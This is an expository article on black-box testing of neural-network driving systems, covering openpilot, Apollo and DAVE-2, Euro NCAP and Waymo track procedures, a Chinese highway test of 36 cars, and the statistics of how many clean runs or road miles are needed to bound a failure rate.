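# Black-box testing of driving systems and other controllers built on deep neural networks

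## What does it mean to test a neural-network controller as a black box?

Black-box testing means judging software by its inputs and outputs, without considering how it works inside. The tester supplies or records the inputs, watches the outputs, and compares them with what the software should have done. Engineers test many kinds of software this way, but they can usually read the code too. Reading the code helps far less with control software built on deep neural networks, so testers rely much more on black-box testing.

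A deep neural network (DNN) consists of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer, called an artificial neuron, multiplies its inputs by a set of numbers (the weights), adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. A DNN controller is control software that uses such a network to turn sensor data, or quantities derived from it, into actions or planned paths.

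### From camera to steering

openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from the company comma.ai, makes a good example because it steers ordinary production cars and its makers have published the design. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, describe the path of the data. Two cameras, one with a wide view and one with a narrow view, film the road ahead. A first network reduces the images to a compact set of numbers that can hold roughly 700 bits of information. A second, smaller network takes the last two seconds of these numbers and produces a desired curvature, meaning how sharply the car should turn, and a desired acceleration. Conventional feedback controllers then try to make the car follow those values, as Harald Schäfer, in *Autonomy*, explains. (In the version that Goff and colleagues put on the road, an ordinary cruise control with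 radar set the speed.) The car moves, the cameras film a slightly different scene, and the cycle starts again.

The first network also outputs the positions of lane lines and road edges, which appear on the driver's display but are never used for steering. Earlier versions of openpilot steered by the lane lines and used the network's predicted path only where the lines were unclear. comma.ai offered steering without lane lines as an option in March 2021 and made it the default in July 2022. According to the company's 2026 release note, *openpilot 0.11*, this arrangement remains, apart from a fallback that uses the detected car in front. Checking that the displayed lines are in the right place therefore doesn't check an input to the steering.

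Engineers call this an end-to-end system, because one trained model turns sensor input into a path or a steering command. A modular system divides this work among separate components. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) describes one such system, Apollo, which is open source and which the Chinese company Baidu uses in its robotaxis. Apollo's perception module runs one network on laser scanner data and another on camera images, then merges the results into a list of obstacles, each with a position, heading, speed and type. A prediction module estimates where each obstacle will go, a planning module picks a path around them, and a control module sends the steering and braking signals.

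The modules pass these results to one another as messages, which an engineer can log. If the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, the log shows whether the pedestrian was on the obstacle list. Although both designs rely on trained networks, openpilot's steering has no comparable list to check.

### Why nobody can look up the faulty line

Suppose a car drifts towards the kerb on a left-hand bend. If its lane keeper were hand-written, an engineer could look for the rule responsible, such as a line that limits the steering angle above a certain speed, and judge whether it is sensible. A trained network has no such line. Utesch, Brandies and colleagues (2020) explain in *Towards behaviour based testing to understand the black box of autonomous cars* that the source code specifies how the network learns, while the driving behaviour comes from the weights that training produces. Static code analysis,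 which inspects a program without running it, therefore misses the source of the driving behaviour.

The weights are no secret to anyone who holds the file. A single neuron computes

y = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the x's are its inputs, the w's its weights, b a constant that training also sets, and φ a fixed function, for example one that replaces every negative sum with zero. DAVE-2, a network that the chipmaker NVIDIA trained to steer from one front-facing camera, has about 250,000 trained numbers, and an engineer could print every one of them. But the printout would contain no driving rules. A weight affects the steering only in combination with thousands of others, and the size of its effect changes from image to image. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, designed the five middle layers of DAVE-2 to pick out features of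 the road and the last three to act as the steering controller. They noted that end-to-end training allows no clean break between the two jobs.

People in this field use "black box" in two ways. It can refer to a method of testing in which the tester doesn't look inside the network. It can also refer to the network itself, because its workings are obscure even to someone who has the complete file. Utesch and colleagues use the term in this second sense. A company can have full access to its own network and still test it from outside because it has no good way to use that access.

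Utesch and colleagues add that a trained network is deterministic, so identical input gives identical output. This is of limited help in testing because sensor data from a real road are noisy and never repeat exactly. Two scenes that look the same to a person may differ enough in their pixels to produce different steering.

### Testing the network and testing the car

A tester can examine the network by itself or the vehicle it controls. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, call the first kind model-level testing and compare it to the unit tests of ordinary software. The tester gives the network stored images that were not used in training and measures how far its predictions are from the recorded values, for instance by the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the difference. A system-level test puts the network in a real or simulated vehicle and examines what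 the vehicle does. For lane keeping, according to *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), a typical system-level test consists of a one-lane or two-lane road with a start, an end and a number of bends. The vehicle fails if, for example, it leaves the road. Manufacturers usually begin in simulation, then move to private tracks and finally to public roads.

The two levels can disagree because driving is a closed loop, in which each action changes what the sensors record next. A car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) with its heading wrong by half a degree moves sideways at about 22 centimetres per second, and will be a metre out of place in under five seconds if nothing corrects the error. A test on stored images doesn't reproduce this drift, because however badly the network steers on one image, the next was recorded from wherever the human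 driver had put the car.

Goff and colleagues found that the steering network with the smallest error on stored data can perform worst in closed-loop simulation. They trained three versions of openpilot's steering, one only from recordings of human driving and two in simulators where the network had to learn to recover when its own mistakes took the car off course. On 1,500 stored one-minute segments, the version trained on recordings had the smallest error, 0.361 against 0.369 and 0.394. In closed-loop simulation, it brought the car to a sensible position in the lane in only 5 of 24 scenarios and completed 8 of 20 lane changes. The other two passed all 24 lane-position tests, and one completed all 20 lane changes and the other 19.

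A closed loop can also absorb mistakes. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) notes that such systems have some error tolerance by design, so an attack that fools one network in isolation may have less effect on the whole vehicle. A network's error may therefore never cause a driving failure, and the vehicle may still fail even when the network scores well on its own.

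At either level somebody has to decide what counts as a failure. Testers call this rule the test oracle, and for lane keeping they have drawn it in quite different places. Bojarski and colleagues counted a human intervention whenever their simulated car strayed more than one metre from the centre of the lane. They charged six seconds for each intervention and reported the remaining share of the time as the car's autonomy:

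autonomy = (1 − 6n/T) × 100%,

where n is the number of interventions and T the length of the test in seconds. Ten interventions in 600 seconds give 90%. Stocco and colleagues, who worked with a 1:16 scale car and its simulated counterpart, recorded a failure only when the car deviated by more than half the width of the track. Goff and colleagues did not insist on the centre of the lane at all, only on a position to which a human driver would settle. The same drive could pass under one of these rules and fail under another, so a pass rate means little until one knows the oracle.

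### How much the tester looks at

Besides the level, the tester chooses how much information about the system to use. A black-box test uses only inputs and outputs. A grey-box test also uses some internal signals, and a white-box test uses full access to the network. All three kinds of test can be run at either level.

Bojarski and colleagues tried two of the combinations on the same network. On the road, they recorded how much of the time DAVE-2 steered without help, which was about 98% of a typical drive in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. Off the road, they fed it stored pictures and looked at the activity of its first two feature layers. With a picture of an unpaved road, the layers clearly showed the road's outline, although nobody had trained the network to find road outlines. With a picture of a forest, they showed mostly noise.

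Pham and colleagues built SimsV, a grey-box tool for testing whole drives. It reads Apollo's obstacle messages while Apollo drives through simulated traffic, and compares them with the obstacles the simulator placed. It then uses the results to generate further scenarios. SimsV found weaknesses in Apollo's perception, some of which led to collisions.

The white-box examples predict failures rather than judge tests as pass or fail, but they show the kind of access that white-box methods use. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) trains a second network to estimate the steering error on each frame from saliency maps, which mark the parts of a camera image that most influenced the steering output. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) classes a tool called ThirdEye as white-box. ThirdEye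 computes similar maps for a car in a driving simulator and assigns a high suspicion score to situations that the system does not seem equipped for.

| Access | Model-level test | System-level test |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Error of openpilot's predicted path on stored driving segments | Share of a road drive that DAVE-2 steers without help |
| Grey-box | Activity of DAVE-2's first two feature layers on a stored picture | Apollo's obstacle messages, logged by SimsV during a simulated drive |
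| White-box | Saliency maps used to predict a steering network's error on each frame | ThirdEye's attention maps, computed for a car in a simulator |

Researchers draw the lines between these rows differently. SimsV can also record which neurons in Apollo's perception networks become active, yet Pham and colleagues still describe the tool as close to grey-box. Neelofar and Aleti (2024), in *Towards Reliable AI*, classify measures of neuron coverage (the share of neurons that a set of tests activates) as white-box. They note that such measures require the network and its training data, and that people who test whole vehicles often have neither. Recording neuron activity can also slow testing. Pham and colleagues had to run the simulator at a fifth of normal speed to keep Apollo from dropping incoming frames.

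### What testers in industry do

In *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, Zhang and Li (2019) reviewed 83 papers, selected from 950 and published between 2011 and 2018, on methods for checking neural-network controllers in cars, aircraft, medical devices and other safety-critical systems. The methods ranged from mathematical proof to techniques for making networks easier to interpret. In industry, however, Zhang and Li found that black-box testing of the whole system, on closed courses and in real-world driving, was "still the leading method".

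That remark is based on safety reports that Waymo, General Motors and Baidu published in 2018 and on Tesla's quarterly safety data, not on the 83 papers in the review, only 13 of which concern cars. Companies write such reports partly for the public and need not list every internal check. The General Motors report did mention other checks, including fault injection (deliberately introducing errors) and simulation. Still, a separate group reached a similar view soon afterwards. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) states that industry did most of its system-level testing on the road, though neither it nor the review gives a count.

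*Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) surveyed 100 people who test driving systems about the methods they use, allowing more than one answer. Among those who work on end-to-end systems, 65% reported black-box testing, 50% reported grey-box testing, and none reported white-box testing.

Only 20 of the 100 respondents work on end-to-end systems, so the percentages represent 13, 10 and 0 people. At least three must have ticked both black-box and grey-box. Even if the 20 were a random sample, a count of zero would be compatible with a true share of up to about 14%, the value of p at which (1 − p)²⁰ falls to 5%. The sample was not random, because Liao and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and by writing to 5,200 addresses collected from GitHub. They received 206 replies, kept 90 that were complete and of good quality, and added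 10 people from a pilot round. Of the final 100, 59 work in research institutes, including 15 of the 20 end-to-end testers. They warn that engineers on confidential commercial projects may be under-represented, and those engineers are the most likely to be able to inspect the internals of a production network.

Liao and colleagues explain the missing white-box answers by saying that the inner workings of end-to-end systems are not directly accessible. This is doubtful if taken literally, since a team that trains its own network can read all of its weights. Liao and colleagues also concede that applying white-box methods to neural networks remains an open challenge, which seems the more likely explanation. Differences in how people use the labels may also contribute. Liao and colleagues suggest that respondents who answered "grey-box" may have meant, among other things, tools that estimate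 how strongly each input feature affects the output, and other researchers would call some of those tools white-box.

About 90% of respondents who test complete modular systems reported black-box testing, more than for any other kind of access, even though anyone with the software can log these systems' internal messages. Black-box testing was thus still the usual approach seven years after the company reports that Zhang and Li read. Testing on tracks and roads had become somewhat less dominant, however. Roughly half of the industry respondents concentrated on real-world testing, while most of the academics used simulators.

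Carmakers that move to end-to-end systems feel the lack of alternatives to black-box testing. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), Song, Nouri and colleagues at University College London and Volvo Cars asked practitioners at one established car company to propose and rate open questions about testing. Two questions tied for the highest rating, 4.4 out of 5: how an end-to-end architecture should change the testing strategy, and how anyone could argue that the testing of such a system is complete. Only five people did the rating, so the exact scores mean little. The literature search that followed is more informative. It found 16 papers relevant to the strategy question, all about generating difficult scenarios for the system, and one relevant to the completeness question.

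## How is a closed-course test run, and what does a pass show?

A closed-course test is a trial of a real vehicle on a track or another area closed to traffic. The testers plan what will happen in front of the car, stage it, and measure how the car responds. Because this is black-box testing, the procedure is the same for a hand-written emergency-braking program and a deep neural network.

Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, rates the safety of new cars in stars and publishes its test instructions in full. Its tests are voluntary and cover a wider range of situations than the track tests that regulators require. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) deals with systems that warn the driver or brake when a crash is imminent. These systems do much less than a self-driving car, but the steps of a track test are much the same for both.

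### From the scenario to the verdict

A developer starts from the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system should work, and looks for dangerous situations that can arise there. The robotaxi company Waymo did this before it opened driverless services in San Francisco and central Phoenix. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022), Waymo's engineers could leave out roundabouts, because the service area had none, but had to add pedestrians who suddenly break out of a crowd. Euro NCAP can't tailor its scenarios to one system because it rates cars from every maker, so it draws on European crash data instead. In one scenario, an adult walks into the road from the kerb side, and the car will hit them unless it brakes.

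The next step is to fix the parameters. For this scenario, Euro NCAP uses six car speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h, and five impact points, the places across the car's front where it would hit the pedestrian. These combinations make a grid of 30 cells by day and another 30 by night. The pedestrian always walks at 5 km/h. Before any testing, the manufacturer predicts how the car will perform in each cell.

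The pedestrian is a jointed dummy built to an international standard, and a moving platform carries it across the road. The track must be dry and nearly level. The temperature must be between 5 and 40 °C, with no rain, little wind and more than a kilometre of visibility. In daylight tests the car may not drive towards or away from direct sunlight. The laboratory keeps the surroundings free of anything that might confuse the sensors, including background shapes that resemble the dummy. It fits new tyres, beds in the brakes and, if the manufacturer asks, drives the car for up to 100 km so its sensors can calibrate themselves.

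Instruments record the positions of the car and the dummy to within 3 cm and their speeds to within 0.1 km/h, at least 100 times a second. Robots usually control the steering and the accelerator. For a run to count, the car must stay within 5 cm of its planned path and no more than 1 km/h above its set speed, and the dummy must stay within 0.2 km/h of its own set speed, until the car's own system reacts. The run ends when the car stops or touches the dummy, or when the dummy is no longer in the car's path.

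The test oracle is a colour scale based on impact speed. In a 60 km/h test, green means no contact, yellow an impact at up to 10 km/h, orange up to 20, brown up to 30, and red anything faster. In the main part of the grid, green earns full points and each step down the scale loses a quarter of them. The laboratory compares the colour with the manufacturer's prediction, allowing a tolerance of 2 km/h, and the run passes if the result is at least as good as predicted. A car can therefore hit the dummy at 8 km/h and still pass if the manufacturer predicted yellow.

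Euro NCAP tests only a sample of the 60 cells. For each pedestrian scenario, it randomly picks three cells from the main part of the grid, called the standard range, and two from a more demanding extended range. It skips cells where the manufacturer predicted red. If a run is worse than predicted, the manufacturer may pay for two more, and the cell passes if both succeed. This makes it easier for an inconsistent car to pass. A car that meets its prediction in 80% of runs will pass a given cell with a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8² ≈ 93%.

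Since January 2026, the laboratory has also varied the test conditions, using what Euro NCAP calls robustness layers. Some variations change how the dummy or the driver behaves, such as the dummy's speed, starting point or heading. For each scenario, the laboratory randomly picks one of these that the manufacturer says the car can handle and applies it to the runs in the standard range. If the result is worse than predicted, the variation counts as failed and the laboratory repeats the run without it. Other variations change what the sensors see, through clothing, weather, glare or roadside clutter. For these, Euro NCAP mostly accepts the manufacturer's own data from real driving, but it can ask for a track run in some cases. The standard range carries about 80% of the points, and the extended range and the variations carry about 10% each.

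### A pedestrian steps out at 50 km/h

Take a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. Suppose it needs 0.5 seconds between recognising the pedestrian and braking, and then slows at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. To stop, it needs

d = vt + v²/(2a) = 13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9²/(2 × 8) ≈ 7 + 12 = 19 metres.

At constant speed the car covers those 19 metres in about 1.4 seconds, so it must recognise the pedestrian while the time to collision (the remaining distance divided by the speed) is at least 1.4 seconds. If it recognises the pedestrian only at 15 metres, it will hit them at about 29 km/h.

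The dummy's movements determine how much time the car has to detect that somebody is walking into its path. In the standard version, the dummy starts 4 metres from the car's centreline and reaches walking pace within the first metre. If it speeds up evenly and the car is 1.8 metres wide, the dummy takes about 3.3 seconds to reach an impact point a quarter of the way across the car's front. That leaves the car about 1.9 seconds to detect it. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) includes two variations that shorten this time. The car has about 1.2 seconds if the dummy starts a metre closer, and about 0.9 seconds if the dummy walks at 8 km/h.

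The tester can track distance, speed and time to collision throughout the run, and can work out when the car started to brake. Euro NCAP does this by finding the first moment when deceleration exceeds 3 m/s², then going back to the point where it passed 1 m/s². But the tester can't see when the car recognised the pedestrian, or whether it only detected an unidentified obstacle.

One car might recognise the dummy at 19 metres and take half a second to start braking, while another recognises it at 26 metres and takes a full second. Both start braking 12 metres from the dummy, stop in the same place and produce the same instrument readings. If a parked van hides the pedestrian until the car is 20 metres away, the first car still stops in time, but the second hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h. Euro NCAP has a scenario with a child behind parked vehicles that could reveal this difference, which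 the open-road test can't reveal however often the laboratory repeats it. If the cars were modular systems, their logs would also show the difference.

### How much a clean series proves

Suppose the car stops for the dummy every time. Let p be the unknown probability that it fails on any one run. If the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a long clean series becomes. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a series would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives

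p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

After twenty runs without a collision, the car could still hit as many as one pedestrian in seven, at 95% confidence. Getting that limit below 1% takes 299 clean runs. Even 1% would be too high for a car that meets someone stepping into the road every week, because it would hit a person about once every two years.

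Euro NCAP's three runs in the standard range of a scenario prove very little alone. The laboratory picks the cells at random, so the formula here limits the share of cells in which the car does worse than predicted. After three clean runs, that share could still be as high as about 63%. The whole assessment is more informative. If a manufacturer claims good results everywhere, the laboratory makes roughly 130 track runs across all the frontal-collision scenarios. If every run matches its prediction, the average share of wrong predictions across those scenarios is probably below 2.3%, although the car could still do badly in one of them.

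All these limits assume that the runs are independent, that the software stays the same and that the test scenario represents the situations of interest. Independence is hard to achieve on a track. A trained network is deterministic, so if a laboratory could reproduce the light, the dummy and the approach exactly, 299 runs would provide no more information than one. Repeating the test is informative only because small differences remain between runs. Strict tolerances make the results of different cars comparable, but they also limit those differences, so each further run adds less information.

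Strictly speaking, a manufacturer that retrains the network has to start counting again, because nobody can tell from outside which behaviours have changed. The carmaker practitioners who worked with Song and colleagues listed among their open questions how to reuse safety evidence when networks and software change so often. Finally, a limit obtained on a dry track in good light applies only to those conditions, and the formula provides no way to extend it to a wet street at dusk.

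### Waymo's model driver

Waymo needs fewer repeated track runs because it uses the track mainly to collect data. The programme that Kusano and colleagues describe covers situations in which another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light, and the robotaxi has to brake or swerve. Staff stage the event on a closed course, with real vehicles at safe distances or with mannequins, while a car records it with its sensors. They first rehearse with only one participant moving at a time, and mark lines that nobody may cross. Engineers then turn the recording into a simulation, where they can change the speeds and positions until the situation calls for emergency action. They build some scenarios entirely in simulation because staging them would be too dangerous or because the track lacks something they need, such as a tram.

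The oracle is a model of a sober driver who is looking at the danger when it arises. Its reaction time comes from data on human drivers and depends on how quickly the surprise unfolds. The model tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result, although a real driver would have to choose one. Kusano and colleagues note that nobody drives like this all the time, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road. When the model replaced the responding driver in reconstructions of fatal crashes, it prevented 84% of the risk of serious injury.

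Waymo's software must do at least as well as the model at avoiding both collisions and serious injuries within each of 35 groups of similar scenarios. It must also do so across all conflicts with vehicles, and across all those with pedestrians and cyclists. It doesn't have to beat the model in every scenario. For pedestrians and cyclists, Waymo gives the model a faster reaction, which makes the standard harder to meet.

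The evaluation for San Francisco and Phoenix used more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of which included a pedestrian or cyclist. The software met the standard, but Kusano and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, don't report the collision counts behind this result, so outsiders can't tell whether it passed comfortably or barely.

A pass also depends on what the tester counts. In one group of scenarios with crossing pedestrians, Waymo's new software made contact more often than the previous release. It braked early and hard where the older version had braked lightly and passed close by. Waymo considered the new behaviour more cautious and left the software unchanged.

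Waymo also uses the track to check its simulator. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) mentioned only that the company "selectively" tested candidate software on a closed course. Kusano and colleagues report that it runs about 70 scenarios before each new driverless service. The same software drives them on the track and in simulation. Waymo accepts the simulator if it produces at least as many collisions as the track did, and if the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one in most runs. Because the real car may hit what it meets, the track runs are possible only with soft targets, such as mannequins of pedestrians and cyclists. They therefore don't directly check the simulator in the 52% of scenarios in which the other party is a vehicle.

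Waymo also compared its library of scenarios with events on public roads to find gaps. Its staff reviewed 419 cases in which a test driver had taken over, another road user had started the conflict, and a simulation showed a collision without the takeover. The library had no counterpart for 106 of them (25%), including 46 in which a vehicle had left a parking space or driveway in an unfamiliar way. Waymo added the missing scenarios. It had missed them despite more than ten years of road testing, and a smaller developer would probably miss more.

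### Thirty-six cars on a closed highway

In July 2025, Dongchedi, a Chinese car platform backed by the technology company ByteDance, published a test of driver-assistance systems in 36 cars. TechNode's *Tesla tops China state broadcaster driver assistance test* (2025) attributes the test jointly to Dongchedi and the state broadcaster CCTV, but Luo's *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response* (2025) reports that CCTV later removed the reference to a partnership from its post.

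Dongchedi closed a real highway for six of its fifteen scenarios and ran the other nine on city roads. Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) lists the highway scenarios: a car ahead that swerves away to reveal a stopped one, roadworks, roadworks at night with a truck jutting into the lane, an unlit car across two lanes at night, an aggressive merge, and a wild boar running across the road. Other cars drove nearby in most of these. Some manufacturers let certain functions work only on public roads or highways, so using a real highway allowed tests that couldn't have been run on an ordinary track.

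On average, the cars passed 35.74% of the scenarios. Luo reports that 47% of them avoided the truck at the night-time roadworks and 58% stopped for a child who ran into the road, while 15 models passed no highway scenario. Two Teslas, the Model 3 and the Model X, did best on the highway, each passing five of the six scenarios. There were 183 highway runs, according to ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025). Some cars dropped out with damage, and Dongchedi entered only the best car of each brand in some of the harder scenarios. The figure of 216 crashes in Electrek's headline comes from multiplying 36 cars by six scenarios, not from counting crashes.

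Each car had one attempt at each scenario, and a single clean run leaves an upper limit of 95% on the failure probability. Results also varied within brands. The Model X drove into the roadworks, while the Model 3 hit the boar. The Aito M7 passed the night-time truck scenario, which the more sophisticated Aito M9 failed. Electrek suspected that some of the results were due to chance. This is plausible, because two identical cars that each have an 80% chance of passing each of six scenarios will differ on at least one of them about 90% of the time. The low pass rate across all the runs is much firmer evidence than any car's ranking. It shows that the driver-assistance systems on sale in China in mid-2025 often failed in situations like these, but not how often drivers meet such situations.

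The recordings also showed behaviour that a pass rate leaves out. Many cars swerved towards an occupied lane and then braked too late. A Xiaomi SU7 braked for the stopped car, briefly released the brakes, braked again and hit it.

Manufacturers said little against the test in public. ChinaEVHome's *Tesla Responds to Dongchedi Test* (2025) reports that HIMA, a group of car brands backed by Huawei, said it had seen the "test" and would not comment. NIO, XPeng and Li Auto had not responded by then. Tesla's vice president Grace Tao said that rankings were not the point, while Elon Musk promoted Tesla's "top results". In Luo's account, unnamed critics made more specific objections. They said that Dongchedi had not controlled the conditions well enough, and they alleged human interference and blocked sensors. Dongchedi answered that it had tested all cars under the same conditions and that the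 results applied only to these scenarios. The complaint about control is plausible, because gaps and timing are hard to keep anywhere near the tolerances that Euro NCAP demands of its robots when other cars are moving alongside.

### Tuning to the test

On a closed course, testers can stage and repeat a dangerous event, such as a child running into the road, without endangering anyone. On a public road they would have to wait for it to happen. However, Euro NCAP does not normally run its own head-on scenarios, even on a track, because its target platforms can't move fast enough or a collision could injure staff or wreck equipment. It relies instead on simulations or track data from the manufacturer.

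A course also lacks real road users. A dummy doesn't hesitate, make eye contact or jump back, and unless the set-up adds virtual traffic, the car encounters only what the testers have put on the track. Manufacturers also know exactly what the standard dummy looks like and could train a neural network on pictures of it. Such a network might brake more reliably for the dummy than for people, and more runs with the same dummy wouldn't reveal this.

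Euro NCAP introduced the variations partly to counter tuning to a known test. Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that a system optimised for a few test points can score well and still do worse after a small, realistic change. The scenario in which the car ahead brakes used to have four test cases and now has 77 cells, from eleven speed combinations and seven impact points. In trials before the change, some cars with high scores in the standard tests reacted much worse when a few traffic cones stood along the road or a parked car changed the layout. Changes to the test dummy's speed, direction or starting point worsened performance more often than changes to its surroundings. The published comparison covers only four cars and gives rough categories rather than impact speeds, so it shows that the problem exists but not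 how common it is.

The new rules make tuning harder but still possible, because Euro NCAP publishes the variations too. The bulletin even gives the diameters of the poles beside the pedestrian's path (7, 12 and 23 centimetres). Euro NCAP also accepts the manufacturer's own data for most of the changes most likely to cause errors in a network that interprets images, such as unusual clothing, fog or low sun. Much of the reason is that tests must be repeatable, and a laboratory cannot reproduce exactly the same fog.

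Palao and colleagues expect future assessments to combine track tests with simulation and real-world driving. According to ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026), Euro NCAP has tested one function on public roads since 2026, by checking whether cars show the driver the correct speed limit.

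## How much driving on public roads is enough to show that a system is safe?

A track test shows how a car handles events that testers stage. On public roads, the car meets events as often as they really happen, so a long trial can give a crash rate to compare with that of human drivers. But serious crashes are rare, so a trial must cover an enormous distance before their absence is good evidence that the car is safe.

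### Running a road trial

A trial usually begins with a trained safety driver at the wheel. Under the 2026 rules of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), this driver must watch the surroundings, the car's steering and braking, and the software's behaviour, and be able to take over immediately (California DMV, *Final Statement of Reasons*). Later the developer removes the driver. A company testing cars must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to run a commercial service, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must also prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe.

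The car logs what its sensors detect and what the software does. When the safety driver takes over (testers call this a disengagement), engineers can use the log to work out whether the car would have crashed otherwise. Since 2021, companies have had to report crashes to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA doesn't require them to disclose how far their cars have driven, so the reports alone don't give a crash rate.

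Miles with a safety driver measure the driver and the software together, because an attentive driver prevents some of the crashes the software would have caused. Driverless miles come closer to measuring the software alone, but they still include some human help. Waymo, for example, has remote staff who give its cars information in unusual situations.

### 275 million miles without a death

The formula for a clean series of track runs also works for distance, with each mile counting as one run. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is no higher than r per mile, a fleet must drive about 3/r miles without a failure. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this to deaths. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the distance is

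3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. The death rate for human driving has risen a little since then. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, and at a rate of 1.4, about 214 million miles would be enough. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so showing safety on those measures takes much less driving, 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

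These distances assume a perfect record. With one death along the way, the 275 million miles become about 435 million. Even a perfect record would show only that the system is probably no worse than human drivers, whereas developers usually want to claim that it is better. For that, the fleet must drive far enough to distinguish two death rates from each other. If human drivers have a rate of λ₀ and the system's true rate is λ₁, the distance is roughly

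n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))².

The number 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and 0.842 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Because the difference between the rates is squared, small improvements take an enormous amount of driving to prove. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a 20% reduction in deaths would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. Showing a 5% reduction would take what they called an "almost ludicrous" 215 billion miles.

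Large improvements take fewer miles to show. If the system caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, a test of about 580 million miles would have a good chance of showing that it was better. The test would succeed if no more than two people died. The formula doesn't work for such small numbers of deaths, so the mileage comes from the exact Poisson probabilities. Showing a 20% reduction in reported injuries takes only 161 million miles, which a large robotaxi fleet can now drive.

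### The argument from aviation

Aircraft engineers met the same problem earlier. Civil aviation aims for no more than about one catastrophic failure of a critical system in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously. Two papers from 1993 concluded that no feasible amount of testing is enough for targets this strict, now known as ultra-high reliability: Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*.

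The argument applies to any software, but with hand-written code, engineers can also use evidence from design reviews and checks of the code. They have much less evidence of this kind for a deep neural network, so they have to rely more on testing.

Matching the safety of human drivers is a far easier target than the one for aircraft. At 25 miles per hour, the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death in 3.7 million hours, which is about 270 times the aircraft target. But some developers aim for systems 100 times safer than human drivers, and proving that would take 27.5 billion miles without a death.

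### What evidence from before the trial can add

Strigini later helped to develop a partial solution. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, start from the fact that a sensible company has some reason to think a car is safe before putting it on the road. Bayesian statistics can take account of that reason. Before the trial, the assessor gives each possible failure rate a probability. Together these probabilities are called the prior, and the assessor updates them as the miles accumulate. But nobody can justify a complete prior, and when there are few or no failures to learn from, the result depends heavily on the one the assessor chose.

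Zhao and colleagues therefore ask the assessor for a single statement: a probability θ that the car already meets some demanding goal ε. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, then fills in the rest as pessimistically as the statement allows. It assumes that a good car only just meets the goal, and that a bad one is only just worse than p, the limit the assessor wants to establish. That makes the bad car as hard to detect as possible. After n miles without a death, the probability that the true rate is no higher than p is at least

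θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for n gives

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

Let p be the human death rate and let the goal be a rate 100 times lower. An assessor who is 90% sure before the trial that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. One who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. For an assessor who starts out 95% sure, n is zero, so the prior can be enough without any driving.

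The result then depends on what justifies 90% confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest a separate safety subsystem that uses no machine learning and does something simple, such as bringing the car to a safe stop, so that engineers could verify it by conventional methods. Without this or something similar, the 90% is hard to justify. Like the simpler formula, the calculation also assumes that miles are independent and that the car and driving conditions don't change.

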